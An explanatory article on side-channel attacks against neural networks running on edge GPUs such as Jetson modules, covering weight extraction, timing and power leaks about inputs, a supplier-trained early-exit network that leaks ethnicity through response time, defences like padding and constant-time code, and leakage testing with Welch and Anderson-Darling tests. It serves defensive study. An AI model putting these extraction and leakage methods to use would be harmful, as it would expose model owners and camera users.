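The two studies tested different kinds of errors, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Errors of similar typical size in every weight can ruin a network, but many mistakes in a noise-free attack affect only the last digit of a weight, which the network can tolerate up to a point. Convolutions and pooling made wrong values more likely, because each output depends on several inputs. Once the attack fails badly in one layer, the attacker also has the wrong inputs for the next.

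### What happens with realistic noise

Even mild noise greatly increased the number of traces the simulated attack needed. Without noise, 5,000 traces were enough to copy the small network. With random noise that had a standard deviation of four bit flips, the attack needed about 200,000. At eight flips it needed about 400,000, and at 16 flips 800,000 traces weren't enough.

The noise in *BarraCUDA* was probably much stronger. The available data don't show its level directly, so Qaiss and colleagues simulated the experiment and adjusted the noise until the results matched. The simulated network had random weights, and the attacker received 12.24 million traces and the true values of all earlier weights and inputs. At a standard deviation of 850 flips, the attacker recovered 86% of the first layer's weights exactly and 76% of the second layer's.

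If each of the 16 bits flips half the time, the signal variance is 4, while the noise variance is 850², or 722,500. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about 1 to 180,000, which is why the attack needs millions of traces.

The team then simulated an attack on a trained EfficientNet-B0, using natural images and the same number of traces. This time the attacker had to rely on the weights already recovered. The attack exactly recovered 293 of the 864 weights in the first layer (33.9%) and five of the 288 in the second (1.74%). With so few correct weights from the second layer, an attacker has no realistic chance of calculating the inputs to the third.

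This is the strongest evidence that *BarraCUDA* would not extend to whole trained networks, but it doesn't show exactly why. The drop in the first layer can't be due to depth, because the attacker knew that layer's inputs. Qaiss and colleagues changed the weights, changed the images and stopped correcting the attacker's earlier mistakes, so any of these changes could be responsible.

The noise level is also specific to one measurement setup and one leakage model. The simulation with realistic noise didn't include *Kraken*'s improvements, which might allow an attacker to recover many more weights. On a Jetson, though, Horvath and colleagues tested those improvements only with 8-bit integers.

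### What an attacker can do with an imperfect copy

With 5,000 noise-free traces, Qaiss and colleagues obtained a copy of the small network that matched the original's accuracy of 84.45%, even though some of the copy's weights were wrong. The copy was also about as useful as the original for preparing adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. The original misclassified images prepared with the copy more often than images prepared with a separately trained network.

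An attacker can also benefit from retraining a partial copy. The attacker can usually tell which layers to keep, because once the recovery starts to fail, the best guess for each weight no longer stands out from the other guesses. In the simulations, each additional recovered layer tended to reduce the number of labelled images needed for training, and it also made adversarial examples prepared with the copy more effective against the original. At *BarraCUDA*'s noise level, however, the attacker recovers only about a third of the first layer's weights exactly, so the benefit may be small.

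An attacker may also be able to copy a network without measuring its weights one by one. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, used a side channel to detect only whether individual ReLU functions were active, then calculated the weights from this and the network's answers. In their method, the attacker knows the architecture but sees only the network's chosen label, not its confidence.

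Adversarial examples prepared with two copied networks also fooled the originals 95.8% and 96.7% of the time. The originals ran on a microcontroller. Individual ReLU outputs would probably be much harder to read on a Jetson, because its GPU computes many of them at once.

The argument that recovering a whole network is impractical is also weaker for networks that use 8-bit integers, which avoid the rounding problem. Each weight has only 256 possible values, and both Jetson experiments with 8-bit weights needed fewer traces than the one with 16-bit weights. The attacker must still deal with four weights in each sum and with inputs that vary little in the deep layers. Qaiss and colleagues didn't test integer networks, so it is unknown whether these two obstacles would protect them.

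## What timing and power reveal about the input

An attacker who can't copy a model may still learn something about the person in front of the camera. The photograph sorter performs the same 1,642,496 multiply-adds for a cat as for a lorry, so based on the arithmetic alone, both pictures should take equally long to process.

In ordinary networks, inference time generally reveals little about the input. *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks* (Akinsanya and Brennan, 2024) tested three conventional image networks on a laptop acting as a server. Guesses based on response time about whether a photograph showed a benign or a malignant skin mole were right between 46% and 50% of the time, no better than chance. *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* (Biton, Misra and colleagues, 2023) timed the object detector YOLOv3 on a desktop GPU and found that the network itself took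 the same time however many objects the image contained.

The expectation fails when developers add shortcuts that save work on some inputs, or when the program around the network does a variable amount of work.

### A network with two exits

Suppose a doorbell camera runs a network with an extra classifier, called an exit, halfway through. The layers up to the exit take 4 milliseconds. If the exit's confidence is at least 90%, the program stops there. Otherwise it runs the remaining layers, which brings the total to 10 milliseconds. Anyone who can time the answer to within a millisecond or two can tell whether the program stopped early, and therefore whether the image was easy to classify.

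The observer also needs to know which pictures tend to be easy, and can find out by showing pictures to an identical camera. Say 80% of views of an empty doorstep leave at the first exit, but only 30% of views with a person in them. If half of all images contain a person, a slow answer means that

probability of a person = (0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 78%.

If only one image in 20 contains a person, the same slow answer raises the probability from 5% to 16%. A long run of slow answers would be much stronger evidence, but neighbouring video frames look alike, so they aren't independent observations.

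### Measured leaks from early exits

Akinsanya and Brennan tested six designs that adapt the amount of computation to the input. They trained a classifier to guess the class of an image from the response time, then grouped the images by response time and looked for the group with the most accurate guesses:

| Network | Task | Chance | Correct, all images | Correct, best group | Images in best group |
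|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, no shortcuts | Benign or malignant mole | 50% | 46.8% | – | – |
| Branchy-AlexNet, early exits | Benign or malignant mole | 50% | 70.4% | 82.6% | 27.3% |
| RANet, larger networks only if needed | Benign or malignant mole | 50% | 72.3% | 95.1% | 23.4% |
| BlockDrop, skips blocks of layers | Ten kinds of object | 10% | 25.9% | 98.9% | 4.8% |

Benign moles were easier to classify at the early exits, so a fast answer usually meant that the mole was benign. The leak also persisted over the public internet. With the server about 700 miles away, guesses for RANet's best group were right 86.5% of the time.

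Half the test images showed malignant moles, probably a much higher share than a clinic would see. As with the doorbell, a slow answer would be weaker evidence of malignancy if malignant moles were rare. The researchers also averaged five timings per image in the local experiment, but someone observing a real device may get only one.

Changing the confidence threshold doesn't reliably solve the problem. With a stricter threshold, every guess about RANet's best group was correct, though that group contained only 0.5% of the images. A looser threshold reduced the share of correct guesses in the best group to 75%, but it also reduced the network's own accuracy from 87.0% to 84.1%.

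A related leak affects small sensors that run the first part of a network and send harder inputs elsewhere. *Prediction Privacy in Distributed Multi-Exit Neural Networks* (2023) describes how an observer who sees only encrypted traffic can tell from its pattern when the network exits early. This was enough to guess the network's predictions more than 1.85 times as accurately as random guessing.

A dishonest supplier can make the leak much worse by building it into the model. In *Weaponizing the Exit*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks so that images with a chosen property tended to leave at one particular exit. They rewarded confident answers at that exit for images with the property and less confident answers for all others, and did the reverse at earlier exits. A network that estimates age could then reveal a person's ethnicity through its response time, even if the supplier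 never saw the image or the answer.

Across ten properties, 79% of the images the attack flagged had the property, and the attack flagged 71% of the images that had it. Accuracy on the main task fell by less than 1.3 percentage points, so a customer might not notice. Tian and colleagues studied cloud services, but a camera maker that buys a ready-made network with early exits faces a similar risk if the supplier can time the finished product. In *FedLeaks*, Akinsanya and Brennan (2026) consider an attacker who influences the training of such networks, and note that some adaptive networks are not vulnerable without that influence.

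Exit times can also indicate whether an image was in the training data. *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks* (2022) found that training images tended to exit earlier than unfamiliar ones. For a medical model, this could reveal that a particular person was a patient. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) studies the same question using power measurements from embedded devices. It also cites an earlier attack in which an ordinary Android app read a phone's energy use to look for differences between training data and other inputs.

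### Other work that varies with the input

Some programs and chips skip multiplications by zero. An image of a handwritten digit on a black background consists mostly of zeros, so the pattern of skipped multiplications traces the digit's outline. In their survey, Mohammadi and colleagues describe a timing attack that used such shortcuts to predict a network's answer.

A GPU gains little from skipping individual zeros, because the 32 threads of a warp execute each instruction together and save time only if all of them can skip it. If each thread handled a different input and half of all inputs were zero at random, all 32 would be zero only once in about 4.3 billion cases. Threads that share an input could skip together, but the TensorRT convolutions examined in *BarraCUDA* use a regular loop of loads and multiply-adds.

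Software may take different branches depending on the values it processes. Shukla, Alam and colleagues found in *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) that the run time of deep-learning software could depend on the class of the input. *Whispering MLaaS* (2023), by much the same team, concerns a timing leak in PyTorch that exposes the inputs of cloud-service users. So even a network without deliberate shortcuts may leak information through the library that runs it.

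**Expert routing.** A mixture-of-experts model contains several subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of input. If all the experts are the same size and the model always uses the same number, the choice of experts should have little effect on the amount of arithmetic. *MICRO25 GateBleed Presentation* (2026) points to newer designs with experts of different capacities or a variable number of experts. In those designs, an observer could learn from the run time which kind of expert the input needed. Even with equal experts, fetching one that isn't already in fast memory could take extra time, which might matter on a small device that can't hold the whole model.

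**Output length.** A language model produces its answer one token at a time, so longer answers take more time. At 20 tokens a second, a 20-token answer takes one second and a 200-token answer takes ten. *Time Will Tell* (2024) uses the number of tokens to infer sensitive facts about the user's input. For example, if a model names a category and then explains its choice, some categories may lead to longer explanations than others. The leak comes from how language models work, so it should also exist on a Jetson. In the laptop experiment by Chaudhuri and colleagues, the power trace rose in steps as the model produced each word.

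**Filtering after the network.** An object detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for each object. A second program, non-maximum suppression, keeps the best box and removes the others. The number of comparisons it makes depends on how many boxes the network proposes and how many objects there are. Biton and colleagues ran YOLOv3 on 1,500 images with up to 50 objects each. Both the filtering time and the total time rose in proportion to the number of objects.

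An outsider can estimate the filtering time from the total time. Biton and colleagues timed completely black images, which contain nothing to filter, to learn how long the neural network alone took, then subtracted this from the total. This gave a good estimate even over a network connection. An observer timing a similar detector in a security camera might be able to tell an empty room from a crowded one, but probably not five people from six.

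### How pixel values affect the clock

Input values can also affect run time when the number of operations stays the same, because frequency scaling can turn differences in power into differences in speed.

In *Hot Pixels*, Taneja, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this on phones, laptops and desktop graphics cards. They ran the same operations with data that flipped more or fewer bits, and found that the effect depended on what limited the chip:

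| GPU | What limited it | Effect of flipping more bits |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA RTX 3060, desktop | Maximum clock speed | Same clock speed, more power, more heat |
| AMD RX 6600, desktop | 100-watt power limit | Lower clock speed |
| Apple M1, fanless laptop | Temperature | Lower clock speed and less power |

The researchers then used the effect to read pixels from a web page that their page wasn't allowed to access. A white pixel contains 24 one-bits and a black pixel contains none. The attacking page turned one pixel fully black or white, enlarged it to fill the browser window and applied heavy image filters to it a few hundred times. The filters took slightly longer on white pixels. When the researchers fixed the clock speed of the M1 and the RX 6600, the timing difference disappeared, which confirmed that frequency scaling had caused it.

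The attack took about eight seconds per pixel on the RX 6600, so recovering a 32 by 32 pixel image would take more than two hours, and the result would be only black and white. The attack also relied on the attacker being able to isolate a pixel and choose the computation, whereas a neural network mixes all the pixels together and a camera replaces the image many times a second.

Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which showed the same effect in the A100 experiment with fixed and random values. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* reports that power also depends strongly on where the values are in the matrix and how often they repeat.

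Random and constant matrices are extreme cases, and two photographs of a street differ much less. On a Jetson, a power meter might distinguish a covered lens from a busy scene, but none of these studies tested this. A sealed, fanless camera in the sun might reach its temperature limit and behave like the fanless laptop, whereas a well-cooled module would behave more like the RTX 3060.

### Recovering whole images from simpler chips

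In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) recovered the input itself from a single electromagnetic trace of a microcontroller. They used correlation analysis in reverse, with known weights and an unknown input. The first layer of their network multiplied each input value by many different weights, one after another. The team cut the trace into one piece per multiplication and looked for the input value that best explained all the pieces. About 20 multiplications per input value were enough, and even a modest network has more than that.

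In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) used only timing and the visible shape of the power trace to recover the input. Their main target was the ATmega328P, an 8-bit microcontroller with no floating-point hardware. It converts a pixel value to floating point by dividing it by 128 and then doubling the result until it is at least 1. A pixel value of 100 needs one doubling and a value of 5 needs five, so the conversion time narrows the range of possible values. How long the subsequent multiplications take depends on the remaining digits. Together, the two timings gave the exact pixel values of colour photographs.

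A second method used the division that some programs perform to scale pixel values to between 0 and 1. Each 1 in the binary result required an extra subtraction, which appeared as a double peak in the power trace. This method also recovered the images exactly.

Small changes in hardware made these attacks much harder. On an ARM Cortex-M0+, the conversion time leaked almost no information, but the division time still leaked some. A RISC-V chip with a hardware divider took 32 cycles for every division, which stopped the second method.

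According to Batina and colleagues, the 2018 FPGA attack instead used the accelerator's line buffer, a small memory that holds a few rows of the image while the filter slides across them. Pixels pass through the buffer in a fixed order, so each moment of the power trace corresponds to a known part of the image. Plain areas should also flip fewer bits than edges, because their neighbouring pixels are similar. The test images were handwritten digits, which have simple outlines on an empty background.

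Maji and colleagues write that that attack required all the weights of the first layer, while Mohammadi and colleagues write that it required none of the network's parameters. Mohammadi and colleagues also list later FPGA attacks, including one on cloud FPGAs that needed no physical access and one that used a generative network to reconstruct the image.

### Why a GPU is a harder target

These attacks depend on features that a Jetson's GPU mostly lacks. A microcontroller performs one multiplication at a time, so an analyst can split the trace into individual operations. On a GPU, hundreds of threads overlap, and their order varies between inferences. The ATmega328P does floating-point arithmetic in software, in a variable number of steps, while a GPU has dedicated circuits for it. A GPU also has no simple line buffer through which the whole image passes pixel by pixel.

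Maji and colleagues expect parallel hardware to resist their methods, because the time and power of a single operation are hard to isolate, but they don't rule out an attack that uses larger tables of reference measurements and specially chosen inputs.

The biggest difference between recovering weights and recovering inputs may be the number of traces an attacker can record. A network's weights stay the same, so an attacker can record millions of traces of them, but the network may process a picture of someone walking past a camera only once. It does reuse each pixel within that inference. The photograph sorter's first layer multiplies each colour value away from the border by nine weights in each of 16 filters, for a total of 144 multiplications. That would be plenty on Batina and colleagues' microcontroller. But Qaiss and colleagues' simulations suggest a signal-to-noise ratio of about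 1 to 180,000 for the *BarraCUDA* measurements on a Jetson Nano, and combining all 144 multiplications perfectly would improve it only to about 1 to 1,250.

A still scene gives the attacker repeated measurements of nearly the same image. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 108,000 frames an hour, and *Kraken* needed about 100,000 traces per weight on an Orin Nano. However, that attack relied on many different known inputs, not on repetitions of one unknown image. Noise in the camera's sensor also changes the pixel values slightly from frame to frame.

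### How much an observer of an edge GPU could learn

None of the experiments on inputs described here used a Jetson or any other edge GPU. The published attacks on Jetson modules, including the one by Horváth and colleagues on complete networks, targeted the model. The risk to inputs therefore has to be judged from experiments on other hardware, and it varies greatly with the kind of information.

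The easiest thing to learn is that an inference happened. On a Jetson, the GPU load in the telemetry shows this if the inference lasts long enough or repeats. If a doorbell starts its neural network only when something moves, an observer could learn when people come and go. Similarly, if a voice assistant runs a large model only after hearing its name, an observer could learn when someone speaks to it.

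Timing can reveal a property or class of the input when early exits, output length or object filtering change how much work the program does. This variation happens on any processor, so such leaks are likely to occur on an edge GPU too, provided the product uses these techniques and the observer can time single inferences. The accuracy may be quite different, because a Jetson's clock varies and other programs may delay the answer. There is much less reason to expect such a leak from an ordinary network that does a fixed amount of work.

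The input's content is by far the hardest thing to recover. The successful attacks required a simple processor or an accelerator with a predictable flow of pixels, and none of the evidence suggests that a single trace from a Jetson could reconstruct a face.

### Constant-time code and padding

The direct remedy for timing leaks is constant-time code, which takes the same number of steps for every input. Maji and colleagues wrote a version of ReLU without a branch. The program uses the number's sign to build a mask, which is all zeros for negative numbers and all ones for the rest, then keeps only the bits where the mask has a one. It returns 123 for 123 and 0 for −123, after the same steps.

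Replacing floating-point numbers with a fixed-point format also made multiplication take constant time. On the ATmega328P, 25 multiply-adds took about 25% longer, rising from 6,828 to 8,541 cycles. On the ARM chip, they became much faster, falling from 8,406 to 2,258 cycles, because the new format suited its hardware multiplier. Constant-time code is therefore not always slower, at least on chips that previously did floating-point arithmetic in software.

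It doesn't hide power differences, though. A mask of eight ones uses a different amount of power than a mask of eight zeros, and a statistical test could distinguish positive inputs from negative ones after a little more than 25 measurements.

The usual remedy for the timing leak from early exits is padding, which delays fast answers until a slow one would have finished. If 60% of the doorbell's images leave at the first exit, the average time without padding is 6.4 milliseconds. Padding every answer to 10 milliseconds raises the average by 56% and removes the speed advantage of the early exit.

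A camera that processes 30 frames a second has 33 milliseconds for each frame, so it could release every answer at a fixed point in that interval without falling behind. The GPU could still idle after an easy image to save energy. This would hide which exit each image took from someone who times the answers over a network, but not from someone who can measure the device's power or GPU load.

Filling the gap with dummy calculations would make the power trace more even, but it would waste the energy that the early exit was meant to save. It may also fail to hide the exit. *GATEBLEED* (2025) examined an early-exit network whose two paths took essentially the same time on an Intel CPU with a built-in matrix unit. The processor switches the matrix unit off when it is idle, and the delay when it switches back on reveals whether a program used it recently. Using this delay, the attack detected 99.99%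 of early exits, with false alarms in 0.54% of the other cases. The experiment didn't involve a GPU, but it shows that dummy work has to use the same parts of the chip as the real work.

Padding is least practical when the longest case is extremely long. Biton and colleagues found that their object filter could take minutes or hours on specially prepared images, which is too long a delay between frames for a live camera. A developer could instead limit the number of boxes, at the risk of missing objects in a crowd, or choose a detector that needs no filter. Biton and colleagues report that some of these detectors perform as well as conventional ones. Language models have a similar problem, since padding a 20-piece answer to 200 pieces makes it ten times as long.

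To prevent leaks through frequency scaling, Taneja and colleagues suggest better cooling or running the chip well below its limits, so that it never has to slow down. On a Jetson, the owner could choose a lower-power mode, though this would slow inference. This approach has limits, because on the RTX 3060, power and temperature still varied with the data when the clock speed didn't.

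## Testing for leakage against a baseline before deployment

A developer who has added padding or constant-time code still needs to check that it works on the actual device. Developers usually run the same job many times in two groups that differ only in the secret, then test whether the measurements differ between the groups by more than chance would explain. This test doesn't require them to carry out an attack or choose a specific one to defend against.

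The method comes from cryptography. In *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, Whitnall and Oswald trace it to 2011, when Cryptography Research (now Rambus) presented it as Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA). The 2016 edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 17825 relies on TVLA alone to judge whether common types of encryption resist attacks such as correlation analysis.

### Recording the baseline

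A baseline profile is the defender's record of how the device behaves under known, trusted work. It can include run times, telemetry and laboratory traces. NVIDIA warns that two runs of the same TensorRT engine on the same GPU can differ by tens of per cent if the clock behaves differently, which would swamp most leaks. The developer therefore has to control or log several conditions:

| Condition | How it can distort the comparison | What to do |
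|---|---|---|
| Power mode and clocks | A slower clock lengthens every run | Fix the mode and log the actual clocks |
| Temperature and fan | A hotter chip draws more power at the same clock speed | Wait until the temperature settles, then log it |
| Warm-up and pace | Clocks start low, and pauses let the chip cool | Discard the first runs and keep to the product's normal frame rate |
| Background load | Other programs compete for the GPU and memory | Stop unnecessary programs and log the load |
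| Software | A rebuilt engine may use different GPU kernels | Record all versions and use one saved engine throughout |

The name of the power mode is not enough to identify the GPU's clock cap. On the 8-gigabyte Orin Nano, the 15-watt mode caps the GPU at 625 MHz in the original configuration and at 612 MHz in the newer "Super" configuration, according to NVIDIA. The newer configuration defaults to a 25-watt mode with a cap of 918 MHz. The unconstrained mode, MAXN, is a poor choice for a baseline because the hardware throttles the clocks whenever the module exceeds its power budget.

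NVIDIA's benchmarking tool for TensorRT runs the network for at least 200 milliseconds before it starts timing. That gives the clocks time to rise, but a heatsink takes much longer to warm up. The fan can also start partway through a test. In one of NVIDIA's example settings, it stays off until the module reaches 50 °C.

Fixing the clock speed makes small differences easier to see, but it can hide a leak caused by frequency scaling, like the one in Taneja and colleagues' pixel experiment. The developer should therefore repeat the test with the settings customers will use.

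### Changing only the secret

The developer tests whether a weight leaks by changing it while keeping the inputs the same. To test whether the input leaks, the developer keeps the network the same and compares groups of inputs, such as images with and without people. Each group needs many different images, because repeating one image per group would only show that those two images differ. Comparing two models is rarely informative unless the developer has tried to make them look alike, since different architectures nearly always have different run times.

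The most common design is fixed-versus-random testing, which compares two groups of runs. The secret keeps the same value throughout one group and gets a new random value for every run in the other. If the reading at some point in the trace depends on the secret's value, the average reading at that point will usually differ between the groups.

A fixed-versus-random test can miss a leak if the fixed value happens to be typical. Whitnall and Oswald give the example of the number 15, which has four 1 bits when written as a byte, exactly the average for random bytes. If the signal follows the Hamming weight (the number of 1 bits), the fixed and random groups have the same average signal. Trying several fixed values reduces this risk.

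In a fixed-versus-random test, changing a weight may also change something else about the run. Horvath and colleagues used this kind of test to locate the weights in their Jetson traces. Their software had to create a new CUDA context, the GPU's working state for a program, each time the weight changed, but not for the fixed-weight group. This extra step could have caused a difference between the groups, so the team checked a few weights by correlating the readings with the predicted partial sums. Creating a new context for every run in both groups would make the comparison cleaner.

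### Welch's t-test

TVLA compares the two groups with Welch's t-test:

t = (mean of group A − mean of group B) ÷ √(variance of A ÷ runs in A + variance of B ÷ runs in B).

The t-statistic is the observed difference divided by how much that difference would typically vary by chance. By convention, the tester flags a leak if t is above 4.5 or below −4.5. If there is no leak, a single test with many runs has about a 1 in 147,000 chance of crossing this threshold.

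Suppose a camera's network takes an average of 12.00 milliseconds to process an empty scene and 12.03 milliseconds to process a scene with a person, with a standard deviation of 0.20 milliseconds in both groups. With 1,000 runs per group, the standard error of the difference is 0.0089, so the magnitude of t is 0.03 ÷ 0.0089 = 3.4, which is below the threshold, and the tester flags nothing. With 4,000 runs per group, the standard error is half as large and t rises to 6.7, well above the threshold.

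The test would detect the same leak about half the time with 1,800 runs per group and about 90% of the time with 3,000. A pass therefore holds only for the number of runs tested. A useful test report also includes the size of the timing difference the test could have detected. Here, 1,000 runs per group would reveal a difference of 0.05 milliseconds about 90% of the time, but would probably miss one of 0.03 milliseconds.

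The developer can set the number of runs in advance to match a plausible attacker. This can be a minimum number of traces, such as a million, or the number an attacker could collect in a given time, such as a day (Rambus slides, 2015).

Whitnall and Oswald measure the size of a leak as the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, which is 0.15 in the camera example. In their attacks on encryption running on two microcontrollers and an RFID chip, leaks as small as about 0.04 were enough to recover part of the key. Detecting a leak of that size takes about 32,000 traces in total, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the leak. Detecting a leak of 0.001 takes nearly 52 million. The standard's stricter level calls for 100,000 traces.

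### Leaks that don't change the average

A t-test compares only averages, so it can miss a leak that changes how widely the readings spread. For example, the fixed byte 15 has four 1 bits, and random bytes also have four on average, so the average signals are equal. But a random byte can have anywhere from zero to eight 1 bits, so the signals from random bytes vary more.

Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Beyond TVLA*, propose using the Anderson-Darling test for neural networks, because it compares the whole distribution of readings. With n readings in each group, the tester sorts all 2n from lowest to highest and calculates

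A² = sum of (2Mᵢ − i)² ÷ (i × (2n − i)), for i from 1 to 2n − 1,

where Mᵢ is how many of the i lowest readings come from the first group. If the groups behave alike, that is about half of them, so 2Mᵢ is close to i and each term is small.

The division gives more weight to the lowest and highest readings. Suppose each group has 1,000 readings. If 30 of the lowest 100 come from the first group, instead of the expected 50, the term for i = 100 is 0.0084. If 480 of the lowest 1,000 come from the first group, instead of the expected 500, the shortfall is also 20, but the term for i = 1,000 is only 0.0016. The tester flags a leak if A² exceeds 11.18, which gives the same risk of a false alarm as a t-value threshold of 4.5.

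Mikulec and colleagues tried both tests on an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller running at about 7.4 MHz, not on a GPU. The microcontroller calculated one neuron of a network that reads handwritten digits. Shuffling protected the neuron's 784 multiply-adds. They changed only one input value between the groups and recorded 25,000 traces per group in each of four experiments.

With about 20,000 or more traces per group, the Anderson-Darling test consistently flagged a leak in all four experiments. The t-test generally stayed close to its threshold, even with all 25,000 traces. In the experiment the paper shows in detail, the Anderson-Darling test flagged three of 108,300 points in time, and the t-test flagged none.

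Three flagged moments are weak evidence alone, since an average of 0.7 would be flagged by chance if the moments were independent. The team therefore used correlation analysis to check whether the flagged moments would help an attacker. The analysis found the correct exponent of a weight when it used the two strongest moments from the Anderson-Darling test and up to 50,000 traces, but not when it used the two strongest from the t-test.

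The exponent shows only that the weight's size is between 0.0625 and 0.125, not its sign or exact value. The attacker also knew that the weight was between −0.5 and 0.5, which left 14 possible exponents. The experiment is a good reason to use both tests, but its trace counts don't apply to a Jetson, where hundreds of threads add noise.

Pearson's chi-squared test, which *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) lists among the common methods, can also detect differences in spread. However, the tester must first sort the readings into bins. The best number of bins in Mikulec and colleagues' experiments ranged from 10 to 50, so a poor choice could weaken the test.

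### False alarms

A tester usually checks each reading in a trace separately. The threshold of 4.5 assumes a single test, as *Rosita++* (2021) points out, so it is too low for long traces. At that threshold, a trace of 400,000 readings, like that of the first layer in *BarraCUDA*'s 16-bit test, would produce two or three false alarms if the readings were independent.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable overall risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. For an overall risk of 5% across 400,000 readings, it raises the threshold to about 5.3, but this also means missing more weak leaks.

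Another way to reduce false alarms is to collect a second, independent set of traces and count a leak only if both sets exceed the threshold at the same moment and in the same direction. With a threshold of 4.5, this cuts the risk of a false alarm somewhere in the 400,000 readings to about 1 in 100,000. Whitnall and Oswald criticise the 2016 standard for allowing a 5% risk of a false alarm in each test. At that level, a trace of only 600 readings is more likely than not to produce a false alarm, even if the test is repeated on a second set.

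Repeating a test doesn't correct a mistake that the tester makes every time. Suppose the developer always records all the empty scenes first and all the scenes with people afterwards, when the camera is warmer and its clock is 1% slower. The scenes with people take 0.12 milliseconds longer, and with 1,000 runs per group t is 13.4, although the network leaks nothing.

Mikulec and colleagues alternated between the groups to reduce the effect of drift. A random order is safer, because one run can affect the next, for example through data left in a cache. The developer can also check the set-up by giving both groups the same secret, so that any difference between them comes from the measurements.

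Even in random order, neighbouring runs may resemble each other because they share a temperature or clock speed. The t-test treats them as independent, so it can underestimate how much the averages vary by chance. *SILENT* (Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier tool reported a timing leak in mbedTLS, an encryption library, although researchers could find no cause in the code. The SILENT test estimates how long the dependence between runs lasts and allows for it. It found no leak in the same data.

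SILENT can also estimate how many runs a test needs. For a known leak of about 20 clock cycles in other encryption software, it estimated from 300 initial measurements that 785 runs would detect the leak 90% of the time. The actual rate was 69%, so a tester should collect more runs than SILENT estimates. Dunsche and colleagues tested CPU software, but a Jetson's varying clock and temperature could easily cause the same problems.

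### Finding the cause in a CUDA program

Statistical tests can show that a device leaks, but the developer still has to find the responsible part of the program. For CPU software, Dunsche and colleagues describe tools that search the code for operations that depend on a secret. They also describe tools that run the program with different inputs and compare the paths it takes. These cover only the inputs and paths tested.

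NVIDIA's profiler Nsight Systems allows a similar comparison for CUDA programs, although it is designed for improving performance. It records GPU kernels and their run times, memory copies, and calls to CUDA functions. TensorRT labels the layers in these recordings, so the developer can match kernels to layers. If a network exits early for one image but not for another, the recording for the first image will lack the kernels of the later layers.

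This comparison only covers whole GPU kernels, so two recordings can list the same kernels even if the threads inside them took different branches or read from different addresses. The recordings also don't show how many bits flipped, so the developer still needs power or emission measurements. Because detailed labels can slow the program down, it is better to collect the timings for the t-test in separate runs.

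The developer can also look for possible leaks in the network's description. One TensorRT layer lists the positions of all non-zero values, so the size of its output depends on the input. Loops and if-else conditions are worth checking too. Before release, the developer can rebuild the engine without layer labels, since these would help an attacker who gains access to a profiler.

### When a detected leak matters

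Schneider (2015), in *Leakage Assessment Methodology*, notes that an attacker can't always exploit a leak found by a fixed-versus-random test. One reason is that the difference between the traces may reveal only what the attacker already knows. For example, if the tester varies the input to check whether the weights are safe, loading the input from memory can make the traces differ without revealing anything about the weights.

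The leak may also be too weak for the attacker's purpose. In the camera example, an observer who guesses "person" whenever an answer takes longer than 12.015 milliseconds is right only 53% of the time. Averaging about 480 independent timings of the same scene would raise the accuracy to 95%. At 30 frames a second, that takes 16 seconds, which is too slow to detect someone walking past but fast enough to detect someone asleep on the sofa.

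Recovering a value usually takes far more traces than detecting that it leaks. On the Jetson Nano, Horvath and colleagues detected leakage from the first weight with 30,000 traces, but needed up to 20 million to recover weights.

With enough runs, a tester will find some difference in almost any device. SILENT lets the developer set a limit in advance for what counts as a negligible difference, then tests whether the real difference exceeds it. When Dunsche and colleagues set this limit at 40 clock cycles, the tool flagged the 20-cycle leak in 11% of tests, close to the 10% false-alarm rate they had chosen. Running an ordinary t-test and ignoring small differences afterwards doesn't control false alarms in the same way.

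The right limit for a negligible timing difference depends on the attacker, and experts disagree about it. Dunsche and colleagues cite one estimate that attackers on a local network can't exploit differences below 100 nanoseconds, and another that even a difference of one clock cycle can be detectable. The camera's difference of 0.03 milliseconds (30,000 nanoseconds) is 300 times the first estimate, so its developer would have trouble calling it negligible.

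## Watching for departures from a baseline during operation

After the product ships, a live monitor can measure the device while it runs and raise an alarm if the measurements differ too much from the baseline profile. It can only detect activity that changes something it measures, so it misses some of the most effective attacks on edge GPUs.

### What a live monitor can detect

| Activity | Effect on the device | Can a monitor detect it? |
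|---|---|---|
| Altered or skipped GPU kernels | Different instructions, memory traffic and run time | Often |
| A spy program competing for the GPU | Delays and extra memory traffic | Sometimes, depending on how much of the GPU it uses |
| An undeclared job, such as cryptocurrency mining | Extra load and power | Usually, if the baseline covers all normal work |
| A program reading telemetry | A little extra CPU work | Rarely, though the operating system can log who opens the sensor files |
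| A probe or antenna | Practically none | No |

A probe above the chip picks up a field that the chip radiates anyway. The probe does not change the network's speed or power draw, so a monitor that compares these with a baseline cannot detect it.

Even a sensor plugged into the device may go unnoticed. Arefin and Serwadda (2024), in *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights*, connected a small power sensor to the ports of a desktop computer. The GPU's changing load slightly disturbed the power supply it shared with the ports, and these disturbances were enough to identify the family of network the GPU was running. The computer raised no alert when the sensor was on the USB port because the sensor didn't use the port's data lines. On the HDMI port, the computer treated the sensor as an ordinary display.

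A device can detect some preparations for a physical attack, because removing the heatsink makes the chip run hotter and a switch in the case can register when someone opens it. But an attacker who owns the device can disconnect it from the network so that no alarm reaches the manufacturer. Live monitoring therefore mainly helps owners who want to protect their devices from hostile software and tampering.

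### Checking one GPU kernel at a time

The simplest baseline is one long trace of the whole program, but timing changes on a GPU can cause false mismatches. Suppose the operating system interrupts the photograph sorter for 50 microseconds after its second GPU kernel. The remaining three kernels then start 50 microseconds late, so a point-by-point comparison finds mismatches from there on, even though the device ran the correct computation. Other programs, a different warp order or a new input size can also shift or stretch the trace. A more tolerant comparison would accept these changes, but it might also miss a real change in one layer.

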